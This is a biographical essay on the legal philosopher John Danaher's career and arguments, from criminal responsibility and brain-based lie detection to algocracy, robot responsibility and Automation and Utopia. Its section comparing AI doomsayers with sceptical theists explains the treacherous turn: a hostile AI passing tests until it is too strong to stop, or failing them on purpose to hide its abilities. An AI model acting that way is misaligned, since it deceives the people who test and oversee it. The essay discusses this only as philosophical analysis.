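# John Danaher: the career and work of a legal philosopher, from Cork and Keele to the University of Galway

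## Law degrees, a doctorate on criminal responsibility and the post at Keele, to 2014

John Danaher is an Irish legal scholar and philosopher at the University of Galway who writes about the ethics of AI, robots and automation. He is known mainly for *Automation and Utopia* (2019), a book about how people could live well without work, and for his view that a robot should have moral status if it consistently behaves like a being that has it. A being has moral status if others must take its interests into account for its own sake. He is not the John Danaher who coaches Brazilian jiu-jitsu.

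Danaher took three law degrees. According to the University of Galway, these were a BCL (Bachelor of Civil Law) at University College Cork in 2006, an LLM (Master of Laws) at Trinity College Dublin in 2007 and a PhD, again at Cork, in 2011. His research involved philosophy from early on. His doctoral thesis was on criminal responsibility, which concerns when the law may justly blame and punish someone, and that question is hard to answer without asking how much control people have over what they do. Mary Donnelly supervised the thesis, and the Irish Research Council for the Humanities and Social Sciences funded it.

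### The doctorate

Danaher explained the project to outsiders in *What is it that you do again?* (2010), a four-page article for *The Boolean*, a Cork publication in which doctoral students describe their work. He was studying the relationship between neuroscience and the theory of criminal law, and saw two problems in it.

One problem Danaher discussed was what he called competing descriptions. Neuroscientists describe behaviour from the bottom up, from signals between nerve cells to the workings of whole brain regions. Criminal lawyers start with rules and values and work down to the mental capacities that those rules presuppose: consciousness, intention and free will. A court may find that a man decided to break a window, while a neuroscientist would explain the same act as a chain of causes that includes no decision. The worry is that we can keep only one of these accounts, and that we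 would give up the law's because the natural sciences have been so successful.

In the problem of enhanced control, responsibility grows instead of disappearing. If a drug improved people's self-control or concentration, some defendants whom the law now excuses because of a mental defect might lose that excuse once doctors could treat the defect. Healthy people might also come under a legal duty to take the drug, to reduce the risk they pose to others. Danaher found this the more interesting and practical of the two problems, partly because courts had for some time been dealing with a version of it, in cases he called "precommitment failures". In these cases, someone commits a crime in an abnormal state that would normally excuse them, but the court holds them responsible because they passed up a chance to avoid that state. For example, a driver who knows he has epilepsy might skip his tablets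 and kill a cyclist during a seizure. He could not control the car by then, but he could have taken the tablets. The question is whether the law may treat refusing a future self-control drug in the same way.

To answer that, Danaher used game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do. His example was divide-the-cake, a game in which Ann and Bob each demand a fraction of a cake. If the fractions add up to one or less, both get what they asked for; otherwise, neither gets anything.

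If Ann and Bob both demand 0.5, the total is exactly one and each gets half. Ann can't do better by changing her demand on her own. At 0.6, she would push the total to 1.1 and get nothing, and at 0.4, she would get only 0.4 and a tenth of the cake would go to waste. The same is true for Bob. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, a combination of choices that no player has a reason to change, given what the other is doing.

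If Ann demands 0.7 and Bob 0.3, Bob may resent the split, but he has no reason to change his demand. If he asks for 0.4, the total exceeds one and he gets nothing. If he asks for 0.2, he gets only 0.2. Ann can't improve on her 0.7 either, so this unequal split is an equilibrium, just as the fair one is. Demands of 0.7 and 0.5 add up to 1.2, so both players get nothing, and either could gain by lowering their demand, Ann to 0.5 or Bob to 0.3. If Bob demands a fraction *y* of the cake, where *y* is less than one, Ann's best reply is 1 − *y*. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly one is therefore an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many such pairs.

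That is a problem for anyone who hopes that fair outcomes will arise on their own. Danaher responded by pointing to experiments and computer models of the game. When players meet repeatedly, learn from experience and have some choice about whom they bargain with, the fifty-fifty split comes to dominate. Some evolutionary game theorists think this explains why people like equal shares. In Danaher's view, that ingrained preference limits which legal rules are possible.

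He then adapted the game from distributive justice, which shares out a benefit, to criminal responsibility, which he argued shares out a burden, namely the effort that the law expects people to make to avoid risk. He only sketched this step, without figures, but the numbers from the cake example also work here. Suppose that preventing a certain accident takes one unit of care, split between a driver and the people around him. If the driver supplies 0.7 and they supply 0.3, any extra care is wasted, and if either side does less, the accident happens. Neither side gains by changing its share, as long as each would lose more from the accident than from taking care. The same is true of 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.3 and 0.7, and the rules of criminal responsibility select one of these possible splits.

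If a new drug prevents seizures, is cheap and has few side effects, the driver can greatly reduce the risk with very little effort, and it seems fair to blame him for not taking it. If the drug leaves him groggy and barely lowers the risk, blaming him doesn't seem fair. But an equal split is much less obvious here than with a cake, because a driver's side effects and a cyclist's danger have no common measure.

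Danaher gave a fuller answer in a 2013 book chapter, *Enhanced Control and Criminal Responsibility*. He argued that the law should hold people responsible for the consequences of failing to use enhancement technologies, provided the technology would have let them avoid the risks of an abnormal state. On his account, traditional theories, which tie responsibility to a person's capacities, can't justify what courts already do in cases like the epileptic driver's. His own "distributive theory" was meant to justify it. Limiting the claim to abnormal states keeps it close to cases that courts already recognise, and well short of a general duty to maximise mental performance with drugs.

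### Lie detection as evidence

Neuroscience is also used as evidence in court, and Danaher's earliest journal articles were about this use, with brain-based lie detection as their test case. He explained the technology best in *Responsible Innovation in Social Epistemic Systems*, a chapter he wrote at Keele and published in 2015.

One method uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a type of brain scan, to look for signs of deception while a person answers questions. Estimates of its accuracy ran from 70 to 90 per cent, and in some studies it wrongly flagged 20 per cent or more of truthful answers. If 100 witnesses took the test and 80 were honest, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would mean that 16 honest people were flagged as liars. Even if the test also caught all 20 liars, nearly half of the 36 people flagged would have told the truth.

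The rival method tests for memories. The P300 is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity that tends to appear when someone recognises a rare and meaningful item, such as a detail that only the culprit would know. Danaher reported that accuracy ranged from nearly 100 per cent in some experiments to 27 per cent in others, where the conditions were more realistic or the risk of false memories was high. Most of the errors were misses, so a positive result was fairly good evidence that the person recognised the item, but a negative result was much weaker evidence that they did not. The best-known use of the test, in the Iowa case of *Harrington*, therefore seems rather odd. The court admitted a negative result in favour of a man who had spent 24 years in prison, although he could have forgotten the details of a crime scene in that time even if he had been there.

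One popular proposal for helping judges sort good science from bad was to train them to apply a reliability test. Under the American version, the *Daubert* test, the judge considers such things as peer review, error rates and methods when deciding whether to admit the evidence. In *Scientific Evidence and the Criminal Law*, Danaher (2010) broadly supported the proposal but thought a checklist would not be enough. He argued that judges need some grasp of how scientific inquiry works, both to get the facts right and to protect the integrity of a liberal democracy, and he used brain-based lie detection to show what that grasp involves.

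*The Future of Brain-Based Lie Detection and the Admissibility of Scientific Evidence* (2011) considered the question for Ireland, where law reformers were debating whether to adopt a *Daubert*-style test. Danaher drew lessons from a recent American decision, probably *United States v. Semrau* (2010). In that case, as *Liar, Liar, Jury's the Trier?* (2012) recounts, the head of a lie-detection company had scanned the defendant's brain during questions about medical billing and pronounced him "not deceptive". The judge held a *Daubert* hearing and excluded the scans as too unreliable. "Blind Expertise and the Problem of Scientific Evidence", also published in 2011, discussed biased experts and a possible remedy, blinding, which means keeping from experts the information that might sway them.

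### Keele and human enhancement

Danaher was a lecturer in law at Keele University, in the English Midlands, from 2011 to 2014. He had first taken up human enhancement (the use of drugs, devices or other technology to raise human abilities above their usual level) as a puzzle about blame, but at Keele he began to defend enhancement.

In *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement*, Danaher (2013) responded to a debate about eyewitness memory. Klaming and Vedder had suggested that courts might use magnetic brain stimulation to sharpen eyewitnesses' memories, since everybody benefits when courts convict the guilty and free the innocent. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objected that permanent surveillance would also help to convict the guilty, and few people want that. Danaher thought the objection was good and looked for a better argument for Klaming and Vedder's conclusion.

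He found it in theories of political legitimacy. A liberal state presumes that people should be free, so it owes them a justification whenever it coerces them. Its procedures can provide one by tending to reach the right answer, or by treating citizens with respect, which includes giving them reasons they can understand. Danaher wanted procedures to do both, and argued that enhancements that help people acquire knowledge would make this easier.

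On getting the right answer, Condorcet's jury theorem holds, roughly, that a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter if the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. As for reasons, Danaher borrowed the example of a government that bans private schools on the strength of long technical reports. The government owes the parents an explanation, but many of them won't be able to follow the reports, and better memory and reasoning would help them.

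Danaher also wanted to show that enhancement might be necessary as well as desirable, because of the threat of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. The case for epistocracy is that if political questions have right answers, and some people are better at finding them, those people should be in charge. He thought that courts were already drifting that way, because judges and jurors who cannot follow a scientific witness tend to defer to one, and in effect the expert decides. Enhancing the judges alone would only create another elite, so jurors, lawyers and litigants would have to be enhanced too.

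I̶t is not clear that this would close the gap.

If the experts also take the drug, the gap between them and jurors may stay much the same. Danaher granted that such differences will probably always exist, and claimed only that wide use might reduce them. He also addressed coercion, including whether police could accuse a witness who refuses memory enhancement of obstructing justice. He suggested writing an exemption into the law, and compared enhancement to the offer of a life-saving medicine, which leaves nobody worse off. That comparison is hard to square with the claim that enhancement is necessary, since a state that needs enhanced jurors has a motive to do more than offer it. His blunter reply was that states already compel children to go to school.

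The chapter on the P300 test applies the same idea to forensic technology. In it, Danaher proposed that courts should use such technology whenever it would probably make the trial more legitimate.

Danaher's *Hyperagency and the Good Life*, published in *Neuroethics* in 2014, addresses a worry several philosophers had raised, that hyperagency would deprive life of meaning. Hyperagency is a state in which people can control virtually everything that makes them the agents they are, including their beliefs, desires and moods. One of these philosophers, David Owens, imagined a "Pharmacy of the Future". You go in because you can't shake the irrational belief that your partner is cheating. The pharmacist has a drug that will restore your trust, but also one that will stop you minding about infidelity and another that will make you prefer casual affairs. Owens thought that if you could change every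 desire, you would have no fixed point from which to choose.

Danaher didn't find this believable. Someone who walks in wanting to save the relationship will ignore the third drug, just as most people would have no reason to take a pill that made them crave chocolate milk. And if some things are good whatever anyone wants, they are still good in the pharmacy.

Saskia Nagel supported her version of the objection with psychological research suggesting that too many options paralyse people and leave them unhappy. Danaher answered with a meta-analysis of 50 studies that found an average effect close to zero. He admitted that the results varied more than chance would explain, so choice overload may be real under some conditions, such as time pressure. Nagel also feared that people would feel guilty about every failure that a drug could have prevented. Danaher conceded more on this point. Returning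 to the subject of his doctorate, he accepted that a pilot who turns down a drug that reduces pilot error might well be liable for a crash. He suggested sharing the burden, for instance by making other institutions remind the pilot and supply the drug.

Hauskeller argued that people forever chasing improvement stop valuing what they have. Danaher claimed only that neither side had the stronger argument, since both were speculating about psychology without evidence. He also argued that curing diseases or making great art is hard partly because of weak will and limited intelligence, and that enhancement could help with both. He denied that such work gets its meaning mainly from its difficulty. If it did, he argued, Bill Gates could make his life more meaningful by losing his fortune and earning it back before giving it away.

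### Philosophy of religion

Besides technology, Danaher wrote about the philosophy of religion in these years. The University of Galway's list of his publications includes a 2012 article in *Religious Studies* and two papers from 2014, one on whether necessary moral truths fit with a morality grounded in God and the other on sceptical theism.

Sceptical theism is a reply to an old argument against God's existence. In the standard example, from the philosopher William Rowe, lightning starts a forest fire and a badly burned fawn lies in agony for days before it dies, unknown to anyone. The suffering seems to serve no purpose, a good and all-powerful God would not allow purposeless suffering, and so there is probably no such God. Sceptical theists attack the step from "seems to serve no purpose" to "serves no purpose". Someone who looks into a garage from the door and sees neither an elephant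 nor a flea can rule out only the elephant, because a flea would be too small to see. Sceptical theists say that God's reasons are like the flea, and that humans know too little of what those reasons might be to infer from apparently pointless suffering that God does not exist.

Critics answer that if the fawn's agony may serve some good beyond human understanding, then so may any other suffering, including suffering that people could prevent. On their view, someone who found the fawn alive could no longer be sure that helping it would be for the best. Danaher's paper, a reply to a philosopher named Anderson, belongs to this debate and concerns divine permission, meaning God's allowing such things to happen.

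## Galway and the first work on AI, algorithms and robots, 2014 to 2016

In July 2014 Danaher moved from Keele to the School of Law at the National University of Ireland, Galway, which became the University of Galway in 2022. He kept writing about conventional legal subjects, and the university lists two articles from these years on originalism, the theory that judges should read a constitution according to what its words meant when people adopted it. He also published three papers on the newer subjects of AI, algorithms and robots.

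Danaher has described his turn to technology as natural. In *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Pondering AI, he said that as a child he had liked science fiction and its questions about what separates people from machines. By the time he was doing legal research, advances in technology were making some of those questions practical. In *Interview with John Danaher on axiological futurism* (2023), Vilaça and Karasinski suggested that human enhancement was the common theme of his research. He said that it might be, if almost any technology counts as enhancement, but that he follows particular puzzles and had never thought of his work as having a trajectory.

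### The blog

Danaher worked out many of these puzzles on his blog, *Philosophical Disquisitions*, which he started in late 2009 as a doctoral student. In *Can blogging be academically valuable?* (2014), a post from his first autumn in Galway, he counted more than 650 posts, most about 2,000 words long, and said he spent 10 to 15 hours a week on the blog. LearnTechGalway, a blog by the university's learning technologies team, reported the same hours after he gave a talk in late 2015. By then he was averaging two long posts a week and started most days by writing at least 1,000 words.

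Most of his colleagues were sceptical of the blog. Universities reward peer-reviewed articles, and a law lecturer who writes about religion and the philosophy of mind looks less like a specialist. Danaher granted some of this, and admitted that he couldn't know what he would have written without the blog. He defended it by saying that the posts turned into papers. He would read an article or a book, set out its argument in a post and add his own response. His article on hyperagency discusses six authors at length, and he had already blogged about all of them. His reply to Anderson on sceptical theism grew out of posts he had written without planning a paper. The people he wrote about often got in touch, and some commented on his drafts, including Michael Hauskeller, whose views on enhancement he had criticised.

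### Sceptical theism and dangerous AI

Danaher also used sceptical theism to enter the debate about AI. In *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), he compared it with an argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people.

Bostrom's case for alarm has three premises. First, the first superintelligence might gain enough of a lead to shape the future on its own. Second, high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, even a pointless one such as making as many paperclips as possible. Third, almost any goal would give an AI a reason to gather resources, including ones that people need to live. An obvious safeguard is to keep the AI in a sealed test environment and release it only after it has behaved well in many trials. Bostrom answered that a hostile AI might be clever enough to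 behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he called the treacherous turn.

Danaher gave no figures, but an example shows how much this possibility weakens testing. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their AI is hostile. A friendly AI would pass every test, and a hostile one would pass each test half the time. After one pass, the chance that the AI is hostile falls to about 5 per cent, and after ten passes it is about 1 in 9,000. But if a hostile AI can recognise the tests and pass them all, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many tests the AI passes. The UK AI Security Institute found that, by 2026, advanced AI models often suspected that they were being tested.

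Danaher argued that sceptical theists reason the same way. They say that suffering that looks pointless may not be, because humans know too little of God's reasons, just as Bostrom says that an AI that looks safe may not be, because humans can't see its long-term plans. Both protect a claim about a vastly superior mind by denying that people can judge that mind from what they observe.

Critics say this leaves sceptical theists unable to tell whether they should prevent suffering such as the burned fawn's. Danaher thought the treacherous turn could cause a similar paralysis, though only in people's dealings with AI. Bostrom had suggested that an AI might hide its abilities by failing tests on purpose. If so, Danaher pointed out, a dangerous AI might already exist, and Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson might be one, waiting to act.

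One response is to call this absurd and abandon, or at least revise, the idea of the treacherous turn. Engineers routinely rely on how a system has behaved in the past, usually with good results. Danaher compared Bostrom's position to David Hume's argument that no number of past sunrises proves the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume's argument is logically sound, but everyone sensibly ignores it in daily life. On this view, AI might still be dangerous, but careful testing would give us some evidence of whether it was.

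If the conclusion is accepted instead, Bostrom isn't worried enough. People know only a narrow range of possibilities and can't judge what a superior mind would try, so they can't dismiss his scenarios for looking outlandish. On this view, researchers should shut down all work on AI and hope it isn't too late. AI's benefits wouldn't justify continuing, since an AI could be useful for years before it turned on people.

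Danaher declined to choose between the two sides. He did note that scepticism is in one way easier to defend about an AI than about God. If God made everything, then everything is evidence of what God intends, whereas a few trials in a box reveal much less about an AI. The comparison with Hume also seems weaker than he made it, because Bostrom argues that a hostile AI would have a motive to deceive, and the sun has none. Danaher wanted the two sides to settle how plausible a scenario must be before it counts. His only suggestion, in a footnote, was that a risk of 5 or 10 per cent may be enough when the stakes are this high.

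### The threat of algocracy

Danaher's next paper on AI, *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), was about software already in use. He had written about the subject in January 2014, while still at Keele, in a blog post called *Rule by Algorithm? Big Data and the Threat of Algocracy*. The post was about the critic Evgeny Morozov, who thought that the mining of personal data threatened democracy and called for "sabotage". In the 2016 paper, Danaher developed his own view.

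Algocracy is government or decision-making in which algorithms collect the data and shape or make the decisions. Danaher took the word from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who had used it in *Virtual Migration* (2006), though Danaher sometimes gets the credit for it. For Aneesh, prices constrain what people do in a market, rules do so in a bureaucracy, and algorithms do so in an algocracy. Danaher used the word neutrally, not to describe a takeover by machines. A tax office that lets software choose whom to audit is already partly an algocracy, even if officials have the final say.

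Critics often complain that such systems collect people's data secretly and without consent. Courts and legislators were already dealing with this problem. In 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data about their customers for up to two years. Danaher set the issue aside and concentrated on opacity, the difficulty of understanding how a system reaches its decisions. As in his 2013 paper on enhancement, he held that a legitimate procedure must tend to produce good results and must treat citizens with respect. He argued that respect requires that people can understand and take part in the decisions that bind them. If algorithms make that harder, they threaten the legitimacy of any government that relies on them.

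His example was an Amazon warehouse. A human storekeeper might shelve books together in alphabetical order so that anybody could find one. Amazon's software assigns each item to any shelf with space, and later plots a route for the worker who collects it. This makes the warehouse more efficient, but nobody could find anything in it without the software.

The workers know roughly how the system works and what it is for, but Danaher argued that citizens would need to know more. If software flags a woman as a likely tax evader, she should be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the result, not just be told that the software is good at spotting tax evaders. She needn't follow every line of code. He saw several obstacles to making software this transparent. Companies and government agencies have reasons to keep it secret. Programmers often can't explain the output of programs that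 learn their own rules from data. And a new program usually runs on top of many older ones, so hardly anyone understands the whole system.

Danaher doubted that Morozov's kind of resistance was practical or desirable, because the technology is everywhere and does a lot of good. An understaffed tax office can use software to catch more evaders, for example, and the recovered tax pays for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky had argued that automation might even be fairer, because officials have unconscious biases that hurt minorities. Danaher was more guarded, since programmers can build their own biases into the software, but he thought careful design might reduce them.

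The remaining option was to keep the software and find some way for people to stay involved. EU law already restricted important decisions based solely on automated processing. But reviewers can't check software they can't understand. If only specialists can understand it, power passes to them, creating the epistocracy that Danaher had warned against in 2013.

He had earlier proposed enhancing everyone's mental abilities as a remedy, but he now found that proposal "ultimately unpersuasive". Drugs that raised ordinary people to the level of the cleverest might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but they wouldn't help anyone follow a system that sifts billions of pieces of data.

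Some writers wanted citizens to turn cameras and sensors on the authorities, an idea called sousveillance, or watching from below. Danaher replied that filming an official does not explain the software the official relies on. Giving everyone a personal AI assistant looked more promising, because by his account teams of people and computers were then playing the best chess in the world. But top-ranked players could be a handicap to these teams, because they were too inclined to overrule the machine. If success depends on deferring to the computer, a citizen with an assistant may get better results without understanding any more than before. Danaher also considered the idea of merging human minds with computers but thought it too speculative to rely on.

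Danaher concluded that the best hope was to combine legal review with enhancement. The law would allow only systems that the most able people could understand, and enhancement would bring everyone else up to their level. He was not confident that the enhancement technology would arrive in time.

If legitimacy requires a high level of public understanding, that would count against much government by humans too, since few people can explain how a central bank sets interest rates. Danaher accepted that citizens already defer to experts, but he saw this as a compromise that we should probably give up if we could.

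In March 2016 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Danaher was an affiliate scholar, announced that the Irish Research Council had funded his project "The Threat of Algocracy and the Transhumanist Project". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, so the grant covered both his older interest in enhancement and his new one in algorithms.

As part of the project, he started a podcast in April. He had tried podcasting once, in about 2010. In *Philosophical Disquisitions*, a later interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, he recalled that this earlier attempt was bad and that he had just explained arguments to himself in case anyone was listening. This time he interviewed other people. According to the IEET, his first guest was Zarsky, and in May he spoke to the institute's director, James Hughes, about the origins and politics of transhumanism.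 The podcast now has the same name as the blog, and Danaher kept it going after the project ended.

### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher returned to the subject of his doctorate. This paper also began as a blog post, from late 2014. In *New Paper* (2016), the post announcing the paper, he admitted he had been "somewhat ignorant of the literature" when he wrote the first version.

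A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian has caused the injury and deserves blame for it, and a court can make him pay compensation and send him to prison. Suppose instead that a self-driving car kills the pedestrian because it has learned from its data to ignore people standing in a certain kind of shadow, and that none of its engineers could have foreseen this.

The pedestrian's family could still get compensation. Ordinary negligence law might fail them, because it often requires that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, but legislators could make manufacturers pay regardless of fault or set up an insurance fund. Punishment is harder. Retributivists believe people should be punished because they deserve it, and only as much as they deserve. On Danaher's account, people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. Neither the car nor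 the engineers intended any harm. Even if each of several hundred engineers made some small mistake, nobody's share of the blame would match the gravity of a death. The family may still want someone punished. Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for this mismatch, in which a robot causes harm and people want someone punished, but nobody deserves it.

He drew on psychology to show that people would want this. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's rules even when they lose something by it. Carlsmith and Darley (2008) had found that people tend to punish according to what an offender deserves, even if they say they favour deterrence. That research was about human wrongdoers, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would react to a machine. Danaher also mentioned the 2015 death of a German worker whom a robot killed in a car factory, which some people called the first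 robot homicide.

People might blame the robot, as Basil Fawlty blames his broken-down car in an episode of the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* that Danaher recalled, thrashing it with a branch. Kim and Hinds (2006) found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, but blamed it less when it explained what it was doing. Another study found that people held robots more responsible the more human they looked. Danaher thought that people who punished robots would be fooling themselves, because a robot's appearance has no bearing on what it deserves. He also saw a danger that manufacturers would make their robots look human so that customers would blame the machine instead of the company.

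Another proposal was to treat company bosses like military commanders, who answer for what their troops do. Danaher thought this might work, but he pointed to the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although he had allegedly lost contact with them and did not know what they were doing. A rule that strict could punish people who don't deserve it and discourage companies from building cars that would save lives, but a looser rule might leave the gap open.

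This paper is in some tension with Danaher's doctorate, which argued that an epileptic driver who skips his tablets is to blame for the crash because he passed up an earlier chance to avoid the risk. A company that sells a car whose behaviour it can't fully predict has passed up a chance too. Danaher replied that the law doesn't treat the makers of other useful devices this way, and that it would be unfair to blame designers for behaviour they couldn't reasonably have expected. That seems right when the error is a freak one, but less so when a company expects its cars to kill a certain number of people each year.

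Danaher worried that people would respond to the gap by looking for scapegoats, such as an engineer who had done nothing seriously wrong, or would lose respect for a legal system that punished nobody. He also saw an opportunity for opponents of retribution, because a public that keeps seeing deaths for which nobody deserves punishment may become more willing to talk about preventing harm. He did not object to robots or insist that the law must close the gap, and in later work he went further and defended some gaps in responsibility as good.

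## The books, the co-authors and the case for robots' moral status, 2017 to 2021

Between 2017 and 2021 Danaher edited one book, wrote another and co-wrote a third, *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an introduction for general readers. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists the book's seven authors as James Maclaurin, Danaher, John Zerilli, Colin Gavaghan, Alistair Knott, Joy Liddicoat and Merel Noorman. Danaher's own arguments from these years are mostly in the other two books and in his papers, several of which he wrote with the philosopher Sven Nyholm.

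### Robot sex and tracked relationships

*Robot Sex* (2017) is a collection of essays that Danaher edited with Neil McArthur, a philosopher at the University of Manitoba. The contributors discuss whether sex robots would do harm and whether a person and a robot could love each other. The University of Galway lists three chapters by Danaher, including one on what he called the symbolic consequences argument. Critics who use this argument say that a sex robot that looks like a woman and never refuses represents contempt for women and for consent, and that this symbolism will make people treat each other worse.

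Danaher accepted that sex robots could have this meaning, but he thought designers could often remove it and that it might change over time. A manufacturer could, for example, give the robot a different body or program it to refuse. For him, the deciding question was whether the symbolism did any harm. He expected that to be hard to find out, and suggested an experimental approach to developing the robots. His reply shows that sex robots needn't be degrading, but it does little to defend the ones that are.

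Nyholm, then at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, co-wrote the chapter on mutual love. He later became Professor of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at LMU Munich, according to Network Capital's *Understanding Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, a class he taught online. *The Quantified Relationship* (Danaher, Nyholm and Earp, 2018), his first major paper with Danaher, was about apps couples use to track their relationships, including ones that log what partners do, turn it into a game or let one partner watch the other. Kouply gave people points for romantic gestures and ranked them against other couples. SexKeeper recorded how long sex lasted and how many calories it burned. Flexispy let people secretly read a partner's messages and listen in through the phone.

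The three authors collected eight objections to these apps. They set privacy aside, because others had already written a lot about it, and concluded that none of the remaining seven was decisive. They called their position "cautious openness".

One objection is that the apps measure the wrong things. The sociologist Deborah Lupton complained that the apps reduce sex to numbers, and the authors agreed that the number of thrusts is probably a poor guide to the quality of sex. But the authors replied that an app could use better measures, such as the partners' own ratings, and that some therapists already ask couples to keep written records.

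Another objection is that good partners don't keep score. Karen Levy, another critic, feared that apps would encourage a tit-for-tat attitude. Danaher and his co-authors answered that informal arrangements often suit the more powerful partner, and that women with careers still do most of the housework. A record of who does what could make that imbalance harder to ignore. They described Bethany Soule and Daniel Reeves, a couple who bid against each other for chores. If she would do the washing-up for $10 and he would do it for $6, he does it and gets the $6. Both find the system fair, but they are not a typical couple, since they also created Beeminder, an app for tracking goals.

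Surveillance is harder to defend. Danaher and his co-authors suggested that partners might agree to some of it to settle each other's doubts, since many relationships already lack trust. They ruled out secret or forced tracking. But a jealous partner is the one most likely to ask for such an agreement, and the hardest to refuse. Danaher (2018) counted eleven responses to the paper in the same issue of the journal, including one in which he and his co-authors answered the others.

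### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm also wrote about whether people should use technology to merge their minds. Their best-known joint paper from this period, *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020), argued that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation threatens it. On their account, how much someone has achieved depends on the value of the result, the effort or sacrifice it took, whether they took it on voluntarily, and whether they produced it through ability rather than luck.

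If a radiologist with years of training spots a faint tumour that her colleagues missed, and the patient lives, she can take much of the credit. If software finds the tumour and she only confirms the result, the patient is just as well off, but the radiologist has done much less. She no longer has what Analytics India Magazine, reporting on the paper, called a "direct, non-lucky, causal role" in the outcome, even though she chose medicine and worked hard at it.

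Danaher and Nyholm called the resulting loss of chances for human achievement an achievement gap. It arises when a machine does good and nobody deserves the credit, the reverse of Danaher's retribution gap, in which a robot does harm and nobody deserves punishment. They sketched four possible responses, including valuing work for things other than achievement and adding a human touch to automated products. Nyholm told the magazine that people would probably look for achievement outside work if most work became automated.

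In a reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard agreed that automation threatens meaningful work but thought the idea of a "gap" rested on several ambiguities. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) separated a weak claim, that automation may open some gaps, from a strong one, that workers will achieve less on balance. The example of the radiologist supports only the weak claim, because she might use the time saved to take on harder cases and achieve more than before. The strong claim would hold only if machines also took over the harder cases or left too few of them for every radiologist.

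### *Automation and Utopia*

Danaher had already argued in *Automation and Utopia* (Harvard University Press, 2019) that machines would take over the new tasks too. The book opens with the sentence "Human obsolescence is imminent." In an interview for the FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he admitted this was partly hyperbole. He meant that people were becoming less useful, not that they would die out. Farming, for example, had employed more than half of workers in most European countries about a century earlier, and now employed fewer than 5 per cent.

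The first of the book's four main claims is that work can and should be automated. Danaher used "work" to mean paid employment, and he included unpaid internships that people take in the hope of a paid job. Under this definition, growing vegetables is work for a farmhand but not for a hobby gardener.

Many economists doubt that automation will put most people out of work, because machines usually take over tasks rather than whole jobs. In a law firm, software might review the documents while the lawyers spend more time with clients and in court. Danaher agreed that this happens, but doubted that it would last. It takes 20 to 30 years to prepare a person for the workplace, and by then engineers might have trained a machine to do the new task too. He also worried about students who pay for their education with part-time jobs, since those jobs are among the easiest to automate.

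He estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of adults in most Western European countries already did not work for a living, and he thought that society would be radically different if the figure passed 50 per cent. He did not predict that everybody would stop working. The technical side of his case has become stronger since then. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues introduced a test made of real freelance projects, and the best AI agent did at least as well as a human professional on 2.5 per cent of them. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

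In a chapter called "Why You Should Hate Your Job", Danaher argued that work should be automated, although he liked his own job. *Automation and Utopia with John Danaher* (Byford and Danaher, 2020) discusses this apparent contradiction. Danaher explained that as an academic he could largely decide what to read and think about, while most people have less of this freedom. He argued that employment in rich countries had settled into a bad pattern of insecure contracts, close monitoring and constant competition, that technology was making it worse, and that people who enjoy their jobs are still part of it. Much of this seems to be a case against bad employment, though, and better labour laws might fix some of it without abolishing work.

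Danaher's second claim is that automation outside work threatens human flourishing. He holds that people flourish when they are both satisfied with their lives and doing objectively worthwhile things, such as helping others, adding to knowledge or making art. He illustrated the danger with the Pixar film *WALL-E*, in which people float around a spaceship in electronic chairs while robots feed and entertain them. They may be satisfied, but they don't do anything worthwhile. Danaher argued that when a machine acts for us, it cuts the link between our actions and what happens in the world. Losing that link at work might be acceptable if it frees us from a bad job, but losing it everywhere would leave us with little to do that matters.

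He traced the problem to what he called the cognitive niche. Humans came to dominate other species by using their intelligence, usually together, to solve problems. Machines now solve some of those problems better, so the book describes two kinds of utopia, one in which people fight to keep their position and another in which they give it up and do something else.

Danaher knew that the word utopia puts people off. Plato's *Republic* and Thomas More's *Utopia* both describe an ideal society in detail, and he thought such blueprints appeal to few people and would probably need an authoritarian government to enforce them. He preferred a "horizonal" utopia, a society that has met its basic needs and keeps exploring new ways to live. Its people might explore space or virtual worlds, live longer or have different bodies.

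The third claim is that people could try to keep their position by merging with machines, which Danaher called the cyborg utopia. Some cyborgs combine a body with a device. Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist, has an antenna attached to his skull that turns colours into vibrations he can hear, and he regards it as part of his body. The philosopher Andy Clark uses the word more broadly, and thinks that someone who uses a phone to navigate a city is already a cyborg. Danaher thought the two kinds of cyborg differ in degree, depending on how closely the person and the device rely on each other.

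The cyborg utopia is attractive because people who become as capable as their machines can go on curing diseases and making discoveries themselves. Danaher thought it might work but carried serious risks. It also fits badly with his first claim, because people who upgrade themselves to keep up with machines may have to keep competing with them for jobs.

That is one reason to consider his fourth claim, that a virtual utopia would be better. In it, people would leave the important problems to machines and spend their time on games and in virtual worlds. For Danaher, virtual activities don't require headsets. Even a game of chess on a wooden board can be virtual, because the players have invented the rules and the stakes, and know it.

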